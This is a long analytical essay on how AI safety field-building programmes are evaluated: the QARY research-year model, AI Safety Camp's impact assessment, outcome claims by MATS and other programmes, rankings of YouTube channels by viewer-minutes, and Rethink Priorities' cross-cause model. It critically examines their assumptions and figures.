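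The unit measures technical research on AI safety, not existential risk. The modellers chose it over basis points because they thought it would be easier to find evidence for its inputs, such as how many researchers a programme reaches and what they work on. Because the unit excludes work outside research, a campaign like ControlAI's would score zero regardless of how many parliamentarians it won over.

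### How to compute a QARY

One QARY is a year of full-time work (50 weeks of 40 hours) by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, done now. The topic must be as relevant to AI safety as adversarial robustness, which is research on AI systems that resist inputs designed to fool them. Other people and topics count for more or less than this. For each participant,

QARYs = s × a × ∫ h(t) × r(t) × p(t) × d(t) × k(t) dt, from t = 0 to 60 years.

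Here, s is the value of the person's role compared with a scientist's, and a is ability. The rest can change over a career: h is the share of a full working year spent on research, r the relevance of the topic, p productivity compared with its peak, d the discount for research done later, and k the chance of still working in AI. The modellers calculate this once with the programme and once without it, and the difference is the programme's benefit. The guide *Parameters* explains that, in the code, each set of inputs for a programme has a matching set for the world in which the programme never happened.

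*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, one of two write-ups of the results, starts with a hypothetical programme that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, and those who do would work on adversarial robustness from year 2 to year 60. Without the programme, they would work on something irrelevant to safety. Each participant is therefore worth 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, and the programme produces 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million.

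This example leaves out the discount. The modellers value research 20% less for each year it lies in the future, so work done t years from now counts for 0.8<sup>t</sup> as much as the same work done today. With the discount, the 58 years of work are worth 2.9 years of work today, and the programme produces about 3 QARYs per $1 million instead of 58.

For the real student programmes, the modellers began with the 1.16 QARYs per participant and replaced the simple assumptions in stages. They estimated how many participants would seriously pursue safety research, get into a top PhD programme and find a job at a strong research institution. They counted a professor as ten scientists, and an engineer or PhD student as a tenth of one. Then they added ability and relevance, and finally productivity, the chance of leaving AI, and the discount. The table shows the total QARYs after each stage:

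| Stage | Atlas Fellowship | Undergraduate course | Student group | Undergraduate stipends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of participants | 130 | 64 | 180 | 28 |
| Careers and roles | 350 | 90 | 170 | 130 |
| Ability and relevance | 3,100 | 340 | 980 | 900 |
| Productivity, leaving AI, discount | 43 | 6.4 | 50 | 17 |

The last stage removes 95% to 99% of the benefit. Atlas loses the most because its participants are still in high school, and the student group loses the least because some of its members are already PhD students.

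### The results

The companion write-up, *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023), covers three events for people already working in machine learning. All three were part of NeurIPS, a leading conference in the field. These are the results for all seven programmes:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, ten days for selected high-school students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |
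| Undergraduate summer course in machine learning safety | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The student group is a composite of several real ones. Trojans are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in an AI model. The Atlas Fellowship mainly taught rationality, with some AI safety content, and the research-year model does not count any benefit the fellowship had outside safety research.

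In the model, the social is about 6,000 times as cost-effective as Atlas. Splitting each result into cost per person and QARYs per person shows where the gap comes from. Dividing the first-stage benefit by 1.16 gives the number of people for each student programme. For the other three, a reader got the number by running the Center's code.

| Programme | People | Cost per person | QARYs per person |
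|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | 112 | $80,000 | 0.38 |
| Undergraduate course | 55 | $6,000 | 0.12 |
| Student group | 155 | $2,300 | 0.32 |
| Undergraduate stipends | 24 | $2,100 | 0.70 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | 210 | $310 | 0.12 |
| NeurIPS workshop | 590 | $190 | 0.61 |
| NeurIPS social | 310 | $17 | 0.48 |

Benefit per person varies only sixfold across the programmes, while cost per person varies nearly 5,000-fold. Ranking the programmes from lowest to highest cost per person gives the same order as ranking them from most to fewest QARYs per dollar.

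A social unsurprisingly costs less per person than a ten-day fellowship. More surprisingly, the modellers assumed that someone who attends the social will add slightly more research than an Atlas fellow, even though they counted anyone who stayed for more than five minutes. This assumption has some logic, because people at NeurIPS are often established researchers, some of them professors, and any change in their work starts immediately. An Atlas fellow might become a researcher ten years later, or never. But the size of the gap depends on how much each event changes people. If Atlas changed its fellows 100 times as much as the model implies, the gap would shrink from a factor of 6,000 to about 60.

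### 150 research years for $5,200

The social's 310 attendees count as about 680 scientists because each professor counts as ten. In the model, the average relevance of their research rises from 0.206 to 0.2574 after the social, a gain of 0.0514. Multiplying 680 by 0.0514 gives 35 QARYs a year, or 2,100 over 60 years. Discounting and the other adjustments reduce the 60 years to the equivalent of 4.3, which leaves 150 QARYs. Dividing by the social's cost of $5,200 gives its figure of 29,000 QARYs per $1 million.

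The reader who ran the code thought a 25% rise in relevance was a lot for one social, and traced it to a line that computes 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 100. The code then divides the result, 20.6, by the 400 attendees. The reader took this to mean that 103 people had each gained 0.2, and asked where the 103 came from. But 3 and 100 seem more likely to be separate relevance weights, because the Center uses 100 as one elsewhere. On that interpretation, the social moved the equivalent of 0.2 people to topics with a relevance of 3 and another 0.2 to topics with a relevance of 100. 97% of the benefit would then come from a one-in-five chance that a single attendee out of 400 switched to the most relevant kind of research and stayed there.

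Put that way, the assumption sounds fairly modest, but it is almost impossible to check at one event. Even if exactly one attendee in 2,000 switches, a survey of all 310 people at the social would have about an 86% chance of finding nobody who did.

The reader also noticed that the code spreads the effect over 400 people, while the model's average attendance is about 312. Using the same number in both places would raise the social's estimated benefit by 28%, so if the mismatch is a mistake, the model understates the benefit.

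Even if the social's true effect were 80 times smaller, it would still be slightly more cost-effective than undergraduate stipends. This comparison is of little use for deciding where to put a large sum. Spending Atlas's $9 million at the social's rate would require about 540,000 attendees. The modellers point out that socials are much harder to expand than workshops or prizes, and the modellers would probably spread a large budget over several programmes. The 29,000 figure is an average for one very small event, and further spending on socials would almost certainly achieve less per dollar.

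Commenters on LessWrong questioned the modellers on the same point, and one asked how they had estimated the number of researchers who changed topics because of the social and the workshop. The modellers replied that they had asked people with experience of the programmes what participants worked on before and after, and had weighted the answers by the Center's view of each topic's relevance. They called this "far from a perfect process" and said they would want to survey participants in future. They also argued that the comparison between the professional programmes depended little on these guesses, because the assumed effects on relevance differed only about twofold, while cost per person differed about 20-fold and the average weight of a participant's role about sevenfold.

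The commenter was right not to be persuaded. The factor-of-two difference between the effects is a guess by the people consulted. If the workshop had actually changed 100 times as many people's research as the social did, it would have been more cost-effective.

### Compared with paying researchers directly

For comparison, the modellers also estimated the value of two hypothetical grants that pay someone directly to do safety research. One pays a research scientist $500,000 to study trojans for a year, which yields 84 QARYs, or 170 per $1 million. The other pays a PhD student $250,000 over five years for the same work and yields 8.7 QARYs, or 35 per $1 million. Per dollar, Atlas and the undergraduate course do worse than both grants, the student group falls between them, and the other four programmes do better than both.

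Readers wondered how one year of a scientist's time could equal 84 years of research. A modeller explained that trojans research has a relevance of 10 and that the scientist has ten times average ability, which multiply to 100. Discounting within the year and productivity slightly below its peak reduce this to 84. The calculation for the PhD student multiplies the same 100 by 0.1 for the role, roughly 0.5 for productivity, 5 for the number of years, and roughly 0.5 for the discount. The result is 12.5, or about 8.7 with more exact inputs.

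On these numbers, one social is worth nearly $900,000 of direct funding for an exceptional scientist. This is partly because the modellers assume that the scientist's grant has no effect after the year is over, but that the social changes its attendees' research for the rest of their careers. If the grant kept the scientist on trojans permanently, it would yield about 430 QARYs, five times as many. A one-year grant may well have less lasting influence than that, but it seems odd to assume it has none while assuming that a brief visit to a social has a lasting effect.

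### Who decides what is relevant

The Center set the relevance weights according to its own opinion of which research matters. Adversarial robustness has a weight of 1 by definition, trojans research has 10, some topics have 100, and others have 0.1 or zero. Someone who considers trojans research no more useful than adversarial robustness would value the baseline grants at a tenth of the published figure.

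A hypothetical prize in the professional write-up shows how much these weights matter. It resembles the Trojan Detection Challenge but costs $15,000 less and concerns "power aversion", research on AI systems that avoid seeking power, which has a weight of 100. The benefit rises from 26 QARYs to 490, and the QARYs per $1 million rise from 390 to 9,900. The benefit is higher because the Center considers the topic more important, not because the prize works differently or anyone has observed its contestants doing better research.

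The modellers acknowledged that two plausible views on relevance could change a programme's final impact by three orders of magnitude, and hoped that an explicit model would at least help people see what they disagreed about. It does help, because a reader who rejects the Center's weights can enter others and see how the results change, which was not possible with Salamon's 2009 slide. But the weights also favour research the Center believes in, and its own programmes took the top three places in the table, though its undergraduate course came second to last. The modellers also say that when unsure, they leaned towards optimism about other organizations' programmes. They had tried to consult the Atlas Fellowship's organizers, who were too busy to reply in detail.

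Of the other inputs, the discount rate affects the results most. The modellers justify 20% on the grounds that new research fields often grow exponentially, so people who join early have more influence. They think that if interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, had started a year earlier, the field might now have 20% more researchers. They also consider 30% plausible, but acknowledge that others think the best safety research will have to wait for more advanced AI. At a 20% discount rate, a year of research today is worth six years of research eight years from now. If research instead became 20% more valuable with each year of delay, a year of research today would be worth less than three months of research at that later date.

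The three professional programmes rank in the same order at any discount rate, because all of them affect research immediately. Changing the rate can reorder the student programmes and change how they compare with the professional ones. The student group ranks first among the four student programmes at very high discount rates and ties for last at very low ones.

*Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* also reports tests of less contentious inputs, such as wages, the number of researchers per competition entry and the share of senior people. The modellers found the results for the workshop and the Trojan Detection Challenge "somewhat stable". The results for the social were less stable, because a rise in labour costs could use up its tiny budget before anyone attended. The student results were "surprisingly stable". These tests are reassuring about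 small mistakes, but the modellers changed each input by a factor of about three at most, which is far less than the disagreement over relevance, which they tested separately.

The Center repeatedly warned readers against relying too much on the numbers. It wanted the models to "support — not determine — strategic decisions", and said a low score did not mean that a programme was a poor part of a wider portfolio. Its staff had filled in most of the assumptions second-hand "following a short moment of thought", then adjusted them for consistency and for differences of opinion between staff and outside practitioners. With inputs like these, a difference as small as the one between stipends (340) and the Trojan Detection Challenge (390) is not meaningful.

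### The ability parameters in the public code

Another reader could not find the scientist's tenfold ability in the Center's code. Every ability parameter in the public files was set to one, and the code printed an average ability of one for each model. The reader asked, "Where is the 10x coming from?", but the thread shows no answer.

The ability adjustment makes little difference to the results for the seven real programmes. In the write-ups, the average ability of pre-PhD participants is 0.9 to 1.1 in the student programmes and exactly 1 in the professional ones. Setting everyone's ability to 1 would lower Atlas's result by about 9% and raise the undergraduate course's by about 11%. It would most affect the student group, whose PhD students are assumed to have an ability of 1.5.

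The results for the hypothetical grants, by contrast, depend on an assumed ability of 10. With an ability of one, the scientist would yield 17 QARYs per $1 million instead of 170, and the PhD student 3.5 instead of 35. The undergraduate course would then be about as cost-effective as the scientist, and Atlas would be more cost-effective than the PhD student. The conclusion that these two programmes are less cost-effective than direct funding would mostly no longer hold.

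The published figures include the factor of ten, since 84 QARYs is impossible without it. Either they came from parameter files that differ from the public ones, or the public files contain the factor under another name, such as relevance. The reader therefore showed that the code did not visibly match its description, not that the results were wrong. The mismatch is a smaller problem, and the reader could find it only because the Center had published its code.

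### What happened afterwards

There is little sign that the Center revised the models. Its public code repository, *AI safety cost-effectiveness*, has only three commits and no formal releases. One reader of the student write-up asked whether the Center had changed its choice of programmes because of the results, or whether it still used the approach, but there is no visible reply.

By the time the estimates came out, the Center had already replaced the undergraduate course with another, Intro to ML Safety, which it expected to be more cost-effective. The replacement is consistent with the undergraduate course's low score, but does not show that the model led to the decision. The Atlas Fellowship was about to reduce its payments to participants, which would have improved its result, since its main weakness was its high cost per person.

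The modellers hoped other organizations would adapt the code or propose their own models. The site GiveWiki linked to the professional write-up in its charity recommendations in November 2023. The Centre for Effective Altruism linked to the student write-up in April 2024, when it was looking for someone to help start an organization supporting AI safety groups. A participant in a discussion of AI Safety Camp also converted that programme's estimated results into QARYs.

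No comparison of the seven estimates with what participants later did has appeared alongside the models. The modellers admitted that asking practitioners about relevance was "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter", and recommended comparing participants' research before and after a programme with that of a control group.

More recent evidence supports field-building in general. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of Coefficient Giving's staff, cites the funder's surveys and many conversations with people working on AI risk, which suggest that earlier programmes had "large and predictable effects" on them. However, such programmes are most likely to have succeeded with the people who now work on AI safety. Their answers can show that a programme sometimes changes a career, but estimating QARYs also requires knowing how many participants' careers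 did not change.

The student programmes would be the easiest to check. Most people who were undergraduates in 2023 have since graduated, and the Center could find out how many entered PhD programmes or took research jobs, then compare those numbers with the outcomes of applicants it narrowly rejected. There were about 24 stipends and 55 places on the course, so such a study could detect only large effects. It would still test the model's estimates of who becomes a researcher, though it could not show whether trojans research deserves a weight of ten.

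## Cost per trained researcher and per viewer

AI Safety Camp puts people interested in AI safety into small teams with a research mentor for a few weeks. In early 2024, the consultancy Arb Research published *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, in which Holton and Yagudin studied what participants did afterwards. The Center for AI Safety had relied mostly on guesses about such outcomes in its models. Holton and Yagudin estimate that the camp spends roughly $12,000 to $30,000 for each new AI safety researcher who would not otherwise have joined the field.

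The camp's organizers commissioned the study. Arb's directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had both attended the camp, and the study names Leech as a typical example of the researchers the camp produced. The study discloses these ties and says Sam Holton investigated independently, although the directors and organizers could comment before publication.

### Who counts as a new researcher

Arb surveyed people from every camp and got 24 replies, about 10% of the 249 participants. Seventeen of the respondents (71%) worked on AI safety or had side projects in it, but people who have stayed in a field are more likely to answer a survey about it. Arb therefore also looked up 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, whether or not they had replied. These camps had all run online, long enough ago for participants' careers to have changed.

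Twenty-one of the 101 had published nothing on AI before the camp and something afterwards, not counting their camp project. Holton and Yagudin then excluded those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people who had plausibly changed careers because of the camp. They also made a more pessimistic estimate from the survey, in which four people called the camp pivotal. Assuming it was pivotal for no one who didn't reply, the share is 4 out of 249.

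The organizers were proposing to spend between $60,000 and $300,000 a year on about 100 participants. Each way of counting gives a different cost per researcher:

| Who counts | Share | Cost each at $60,000 a year | Cost each at $300,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works on AI safety, including side projects (survey) | 70.8% | $850 | $4,200 |
| First published on AI after the camp | 20.8% | $2,900 | $14,400 |
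| Plausibly changed careers because of the camp | 7.9% | $7,600 | $38,000 |
| Called the camp pivotal, with non-respondents counted as "no" | 1.6% | $37,000 | $187,000 |

The cost per researcher is nine times as high if only people who plausibly changed careers are counted, rather than everyone who now does some AI safety work. Holton and Yagudin preferred the 7.9% conversion rate and widened it to 5–10%, which gives $6,000 to $60,000 per researcher. The $12,000 to $30,000 in their summary comes from the two middle combinations of budget and conversion rate. AI Safety Camp quoted only this narrower range, as a preliminary result, in an appeal for funding to avoid closing.

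Holton and Yagudin gave the 5–10% range a 70% chance of being right. With eight successes among 101 people, sampling error alone produces a 70% interval of about 5% to 11%. Their stated confidence therefore leaves almost no room for error in judging who would have joined the field anyway, which is surely the harder question. They acknowledge that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, so some of the eight may not have needed it.

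Other choices raise the estimated cost. The study assumes that established researchers gain nothing from the camp, and Holton said that Arb generally treated effects it couldn't measure as negligible. One commenter thought this left out an important benefit, because the field is short of people who can lead research projects and the camp gives them practice. Holton had expected nearly all participants to be on their way into the field already, and was surprised by how many owed their position to the camp.

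Commenters also doubted that results from three online camps would apply to the others, because leadership and format had varied a lot. One commenter recalled that the 2018 camp accepted about 80% of applicants. Arb agreed that the early, in-person camps had probably attracted more committed people, which was one reason it had left them out of the tracking.

### Converting researchers into research years

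A reader pointed Holton to the Center for AI Safety's model, and Holton tried a conversion into QARYs. If each new researcher does ten quality-adjusted years of work and costs $30,000, the camp produces 333 QARYs per $1 million, almost exactly what the Center had estimated for its undergraduate stipends (340). The reader replied that this ignored two of the Center's adjustments, its 20% annual discount and its low weight for research engineers. Holton accepted both:

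| Assumption added | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|
| Ten full years per person | 333 |
| 20% annual discount, which makes ten years worth 4.5 | 150 |
| Only half become scientists, and the rest count for nothing | 75 |
| Three-year delay before they start | 38 |

Holton reached 75 and noted that a delay would halve this to about 38, which would put the camp between the Center's student group (140) and its undergraduate course (19). But this estimate assumes that the new researchers have average ability and work on topics no more relevant than adversarial robustness. If they worked on hidden behaviours in AI models, which the Center weights at ten, the 38 would become 380. Arb's tracking supports the number of researchers but none of the later steps in the calculation.

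The conversion also leaves out the cost of supporting the new researchers once they start work. Holton and Yagudin estimated from the Long-Term Future Fund's grants that supporting a researcher costs about $80,000 a year. Ten years of support would cost $800,000, so the camp's $30,000 is less than 4% of the total. Including that support reduces the original 333 QARYs per $1 million to about 12.

Holton and Yagudin argue that a charitable funder can treat a new researcher's later work as free if a company or government pays for it. If the same funder has to pay, the researcher is worth only as much as their work improves on the project the money would otherwise have funded. They tentatively conclude that creating a researcher for about $40,000 was slightly better than paying an existing one for a year, if the field is short of people rather than money. They also assume that more AI safety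 research is good and that the camp does no harm. The study does not test this assumption, and without it their data can't show any effect on risk.

### What other programmes report

Most training programmes publish less than this. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 of them. None had published a comparison with people who didn't take part, and none had chosen its measures of success before a cohort began. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one gave a full cost per outcome. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, estimated that at least $70 million had gone into such programmes. AI Safety Camp, one of the least funded, was the only one of the 17 to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full.

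In 2024, the mentoring programme MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts. ARENA runs a five-week course in London on technical skills for safety research, and its latest report covers May and June 2026. BlueDot Impact teaches AI safety courses and has raised $35 million.

| Programme | Outcome counted | Result | What would have happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Working on alignment or control, including independently | 78% of 72 respondents | 78% said a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened |
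| ARENA | Full-time AI safety job confirmed by the end | 6 of 26 participants | All six had their offers before the course |
| BlueDot Impact | "Impactful roles" within six months | 25% of graduates | No estimate accompanies the figure |

The 72 respondents were 46% of the alumni MATS was asking about, which implies a total of about 157. The true share working on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) or control would be 36% if none of the nonrespondents did and 90% if all of them did. The answers about publications are even harder to interpret, because "possibly" may mean a 10% chance. The most common type of publication was a LessWrong post. Thomas-Walters considers perhaps the most significant result to be that 30% of alumni would have come without a stipend, since people that motivated are the most likely to have entered the field on their own.

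More recent claims are larger. In a recruitment post for summer 2026, MATS reports that about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded start-ups in the field. A separate MATS notice specifies that the 80% refers to people who graduated before 2025. *MATS fellow selection* (MATS, 2026), an unsigned analysis, is more cautious and recommends using a 2025 survey, which 123 alumni chose to answer, only as an upper bound. Even the basic shares need care, because a table in MATS's analysis of that survey shows that 83% to 100% of each cohort's respondents had worked at an AI safety organization, while the written conclusions put the current share at 50% to 80% or more.

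ARENA deserves credit for disclosing that six of its 26 participants had job offers before the course, since reporting only that they had jobs by the end would have suggested that the course helped. Another six were in hiring processes, two of them as a direct result of attending. Participants estimated that learning the material alone would have taken 9.6 weeks on average. If so, the five-week course saved the 26 participants about 120 weeks in total, or 2.4 working years. One participant thought that having the structure and motivation to learn the material at all mattered more than speed. Someone who would never have finished alone gained more than the average saving of 4.6 weeks, but such people are difficult to identify from a survey on the last day.

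Thomas-Walters found no definition of an impactful role, number of graduates or method behind BlueDot's 25% figure. Jamie Bernardi, who used to run BlueDot's AI safety course, had written in 2024 that people take such a course because they are already interested, "so you'll never know the counterfactual".

Adding up the programmes' successes would also count some people several times. One commenter on Arb's study started in AI Safety Camp, took BlueDot's course during it, did two rounds of MATS and then became an independent researcher. AI Safety Camp's list of alumni achievements includes two founders and four employees of Apollo Research, the testing company whose early funding Manifund counts among its successes. In MATS's survey, an alumnus wrote that Apollo "would counterfactually not exist without MATS".

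### Applicants just above and below the line

NunoSempere suggested comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed. Programmes already hold most of the data for this, because they score their applicants and reject most of them. Applicants near the cutoff should be similar, so if many more of the narrowly admitted are working in AI safety eighteen months later, the programme probably caused the difference. The full method, called regression discontinuity, involves plotting the outcome against the application score and checking for a jump at the cutoff.

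A hypothetical programme spends $40,000 on each of 100 participants. Eighteen months later, 60% of applicants who scored just above the admission cutoff work in AI safety, as do 45% of those who scored just below it. The programme might advertise 60 researchers at $67,000 each. If its effect is the same for all participants, it has added only 15, at $267,000 each.

Economists use this design routinely. *Marginal Returns to Public Universities* (2025) used it to study applicants to all 35 public universities in Texas. Students who were barely admitted were 12 percentage points more likely to complete a bachelor's degree than those who were barely rejected, and eventually earned 8% more.

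None of the 17 programmes has published such a comparison. The closest example Thomas-Walters found in the effective altruism community was a 2024 survey by Fodor and Tidmarsh, which compared conference attendees with non-attendees but did not use the conference's admission decisions. ML4Good, another training programme, responded to the audit by publishing its own impact assessment and said it would aim to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort.

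MATS would be a good place to try this comparison. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort. About 600 passed a scoring cut, and mentors then ranked the applicants to their own projects. About 120 received offers, and 63 more went on a waiting list. The waiting list is a much better comparison group than applicants who just missed the scoring cut, because even those just above the cut had almost no chance of a place. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications* already tracks papers by past fellows, and the tracking could cover people on the waiting list too. Comparing applicants from the same round would also avoid a problem noted in the analysis, that cohorts have had different amounts of time to publish. In one 2024-era cohort, 31 of 33 fellows had published, against 12 of 87 in a later cohort that had had only about six months.

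According to MATS, information in the applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. This suggests that admission depends a lot on chance. But the figures cover only admitted applicants, so they can't show that rejected applicants were equally good, and the comparison between the two groups should be limited to applicants near the admission cutoff.

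Sample size is a bigger obstacle, because a study would need about 170 people in each group to reliably detect the difference between 60% and 45%, and a single MATS cohort can't supply that many. Thomas-Walters recommends pooling data across programmes. Rejected applicants may also attend a different programme. The comparison would then measure how much better the first programme is than the alternative, rather than the benefit of training itself.

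Ryan Kidd of MATS objected to a commenter's suggestion of admitting people at random. He said that MATS mainly tries to speed up people's careers and that its volunteer mentors want to work with the best applicants. He added that its most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear, which is a long wait for people who expect very powerful AI within a few years. Thomas-Walters replied that looking back at past applicants would not require changing any admissions decisions, and that the time people take to find their first job would be a good measure of whether MATS speeds up careers. Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had carried out several detailed investigations of MATS's impact but had not published them. These may be better than any public evaluation, but outside donors can't use them.

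A more serious objection came from someone who had worked with ML4Good and thought the best three participants in a cohort often had more impact than the other twelve combined. Comparing applicants just above and below the admission cutoff would miss them. Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding applicants are the most likely to succeed without help, which is plausible but untested. A funder can use the design to decide whether to pay for ten more places, but it is much less informative about whether the programme should exist.

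Even a large effect at the admission cutoff would not prove that the field had grown. If an alumnus takes a job that an equally good candidate would have filled, the programme has changed who does the work without increasing how much gets done. Thomas-Walters found only one organization that had come close to addressing this question, 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 cases where it had helped an employer hire someone "who they weren't otherwise exploring". Weronika Żurek, whose review of the field Thomas-Walters cites, expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026 and thinks the real shortages are of experienced mentors, managers and grantmakers. If that is right, the cost of training one more junior researcher is becoming a poorer guide to the cost of reducing risk.

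### Scoring career changes

80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers across many causes, has faced the same measurement problem for longer. It began by counting "significant plan changes". Because a plain count gives equal credit to a student who chooses a different degree and to someone who founds a research institute, it moved to "impact-adjusted significant plan changes" (IASPCs), which weight each change by how much good it is expected to do. IASPCs still score plans, which can fall through or take decades to produce results. Their successor, the "discounted impact-adjusted peak year", counts years of work at the height of a career and gives less weight to later ones, much as a QARY does. Each new unit describes a career's value more fully but relies on more guesses by 80,000 Hours about its own impact.

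Impact Academy, which runs fellowships, based its own unit partly on the IASPC. The unit measures the change in a fellow's expected career, minus what staff expected beforehand. One programme scored 22.8 in total, and about four fellows accounted for most of that, averaging at least an eighth of the total each. Misjudging one person's prospects could therefore change the result considerably.

### Minutes of attention per dollar

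Videos reach far more people than training programmes, and YouTube counts the views. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers*, ranked channels by "quality-adjusted viewer-minutes" per dollar as a first step towards a GiveWell for AI safety. They calculated

(minutes watched × audience × fidelity × message) ÷ cost.

Where creators didn't supply figures, viewing time was estimated by multiplying views by a third of the video's length, on the assumption that people watched that much. The audience weight is 1 for a random person and higher for someone more influential. Fidelity measures how well a video conveys an important idea, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, whose Long-Term Future Fund grant Sempere had examined. The message weight runs from −1 to 1, depending on how closely the video matches what the evaluator wants viewers to hear. Costs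 include the value of unpaid time, minus advertising revenue.

The estimate for good channels was about 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying people the world's average income to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar, and YouTube advertising would buy about 8. A Super Bowl advertisement would also buy about 8, or 24 if the figure is tripled because its audience is mainly American.

The weights account for much of this advantage. Miles's videos had about 31.6 million viewer-minutes for an estimated $1 million, or 32 minutes per dollar, four times what advertising buys. His audience weight of 12 raises that to about 380 weighted minutes per dollar. Abramovitch chose a high weight after asking around 50 people about their favourite AI safety creators. Everyone named Miles first, and three worked in the field because of him. But people already interested in AI safety are a poor sample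 of his viewers, and one critic suggested that Miles comes to mind first because he started first.

That critic, a ranked creator who mostly posted short clips, calculated 389 adjusted minutes per dollar for them instead of the published 18. The creator counted about seven times as many minutes watched and about a third of the cost: $8,000 for four weeks of funded work, compared with Abramovitch's $26,000 for all 13 weeks, including the unpaid ones. Abramovitch was right to include the unpaid weeks, since otherwise creators could improve their score by not paying themselves. Combining the creator's minutes with Abramovitch's cost gives about 120 adjusted minutes per dollar. The creator also proposed quality weights at least ten times higher than the published ones, and no data could settle the dispute over weights.

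The creator also found that the published figures credited one podcast with its whole channel's 17 million views, when the podcast itself had about 1 million. The creator's own most popular podcasts held viewers for 12% of their length, not a third. Abramovitch agreed that the podcast's figures had a wide margin of error and asked for more data. He also noted that the ranking shows average, not marginal, cost-effectiveness.

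People soon used figures like this to promote new projects. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* advertises about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar as "an opportunity for attention arbitrage" and proposes to train 20 new creators. An average from existing channels is weak evidence for that plan, because new creators have no audience yet and most channels never attract one.

*Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* argues that viewer-minutes are the wrong proxy if the aim is to get people to act. A ten-minute video that persuades one viewer to change careers may be worth more than an hour-long video that a thousand people enjoy and forget. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, has surveyed people about AI risk before and after they read an article or watch a video. A change in attitude is better evidence of persuasion than viewing time, but people surveyed straight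 afterwards may be repeating what they have just read or heard, and few of those who are persuaded will act.

If Miles's videos brought his three recruits into the field, they cost at most about $333,000 per researcher, compared with $6,000 to $60,000 for AI Safety Camp, though this comparison is rough. The true cost per researcher is probably much lower, because Abramovitch spoke to only about 50 people and the videos have had millions of views. Asking a representative sample of AI safety researchers what brought them into the field could give a better estimate, although their answers would have the same weakness as MATS's alumni survey.

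## Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model and the dispute over background risk

In 2023, Rethink Priorities released a cross-cause cost-effectiveness model to help donors compare projects as different as training AI safety researchers, fighting malaria and helping farmed chickens. The model expresses each project's benefit in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) averted per $1,000. One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. For existential risk projects, the result depends mostly on how long humanity survives afterwards, and Thorstad argues that such calculations usually get this length of time wrong.

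### How the model compares causes

Users enter a range for each input, and the software draws 150,000 random combinations. For global health, Rethink Priorities took existing estimates from GiveWell and others and put a range around each. For farmed animals, it multiplied the number of animals a project reaches by the improvement in their lives, then reduced the result according to how likely the species is to be sentient and how much welfare it can experience compared with a human. For existential risk, it estimated how much a project changes the chance of catastrophe over a few decades and how many years of human life follow.

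Many estimates account for possible failure by reducing the benefit, for example by 30% if a project has a 30% chance of failing. In each run of the cross-cause model, the project instead randomly works, does nothing or backfires. The average is the same, but users can also see how often they would have spent the money for nothing.

By default, the model counts effects until the year 3023 and limits the population to what Earth can support. One user objected that 1,000 years was far too short for anyone who values the distant future and several times too long for anyone who doesn't. A developer replied that the team had been divided and had compromised. Users can extend the horizon, let humanity settle other stars and set a different extinction risk for each era. But the model has no equivalent long-run effects for global health or animal projects, so a longer horizon can only favour existential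 risk work.

Some donors dislike spending money that will probably make no difference, even if the average benefit is high. The model can account for this by giving less weight to unlikely successes. Laura Duffy, who set the levels of risk aversion, based the moderate one on her own intuition and a Twitter poll. About a third of the risk-averse respondents would choose a chance of saving 1,000 people over saving 10 for certain only if that chance were above 5%. Someone who cared only about the average would switch at 1%. A Twitter poll is weak evidence about how donors should treat risk, though it is not obvious what better evidence would be.

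### What the default AI project costs

The model includes a ready-made example called the "AI Misalignment Megaproject", which costs at least $8 billion and has a 3% chance of success. In the discussion of Rethink Priorities' announcement of the model, a user quoted the default effect of a successful project as an absolute reduction in existential risk of 0.001 to 0.05, or 10 to 500 basis points. This range almost certainly belongs to one of the large projects, since the default for the small AI project is below one basis point. If it applies to the megaproject, a 3% chance of success gives an expected reduction of 0.3 to 15 basis points. At $8 billion, each basis point would cost between about $530 million and $27 billion.

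This project is also the source of the estimate that $8 billion to $20 billion would reduce risk by 0.6%, which NunoSempere mistakenly converted to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. The 0.6% comes from a comment on the announcement. The quoted defaults do not support it as an average, because the average would be only 0.15% even if every success achieved the maximum reduction.

The 0.6% may be the typical reduction when the project succeeds, since it is near the middle of the quoted range on a logarithmic scale. If this guess about the commenter's calculation is right, the average reduction is 1.8 basis points and the cost is $4.4 billion to $11 billion per basis point, about 2,800 times the mistaken figure.

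In one set of defaults, the possibility of harm lowers the megaproject's average benefit by only about 13%. The project has a 97.3% chance of changing nothing. If it does change something, there is a 30% chance that it raises the risk, by about 30% as much as a success would have lowered it. A risk-averse donor would give the possible harm much more weight, and the project scored below zero under most of the risk-averse settings.

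Rethink Priorities did not endorse any of these inputs. The team had planned to supply well-supported defaults but could not agree on them, and it told users to put "very little trust" in the ones it published. One user warned that people would rely on the defaults anyway, and the spread of the 0.6% figure suggests they were right.

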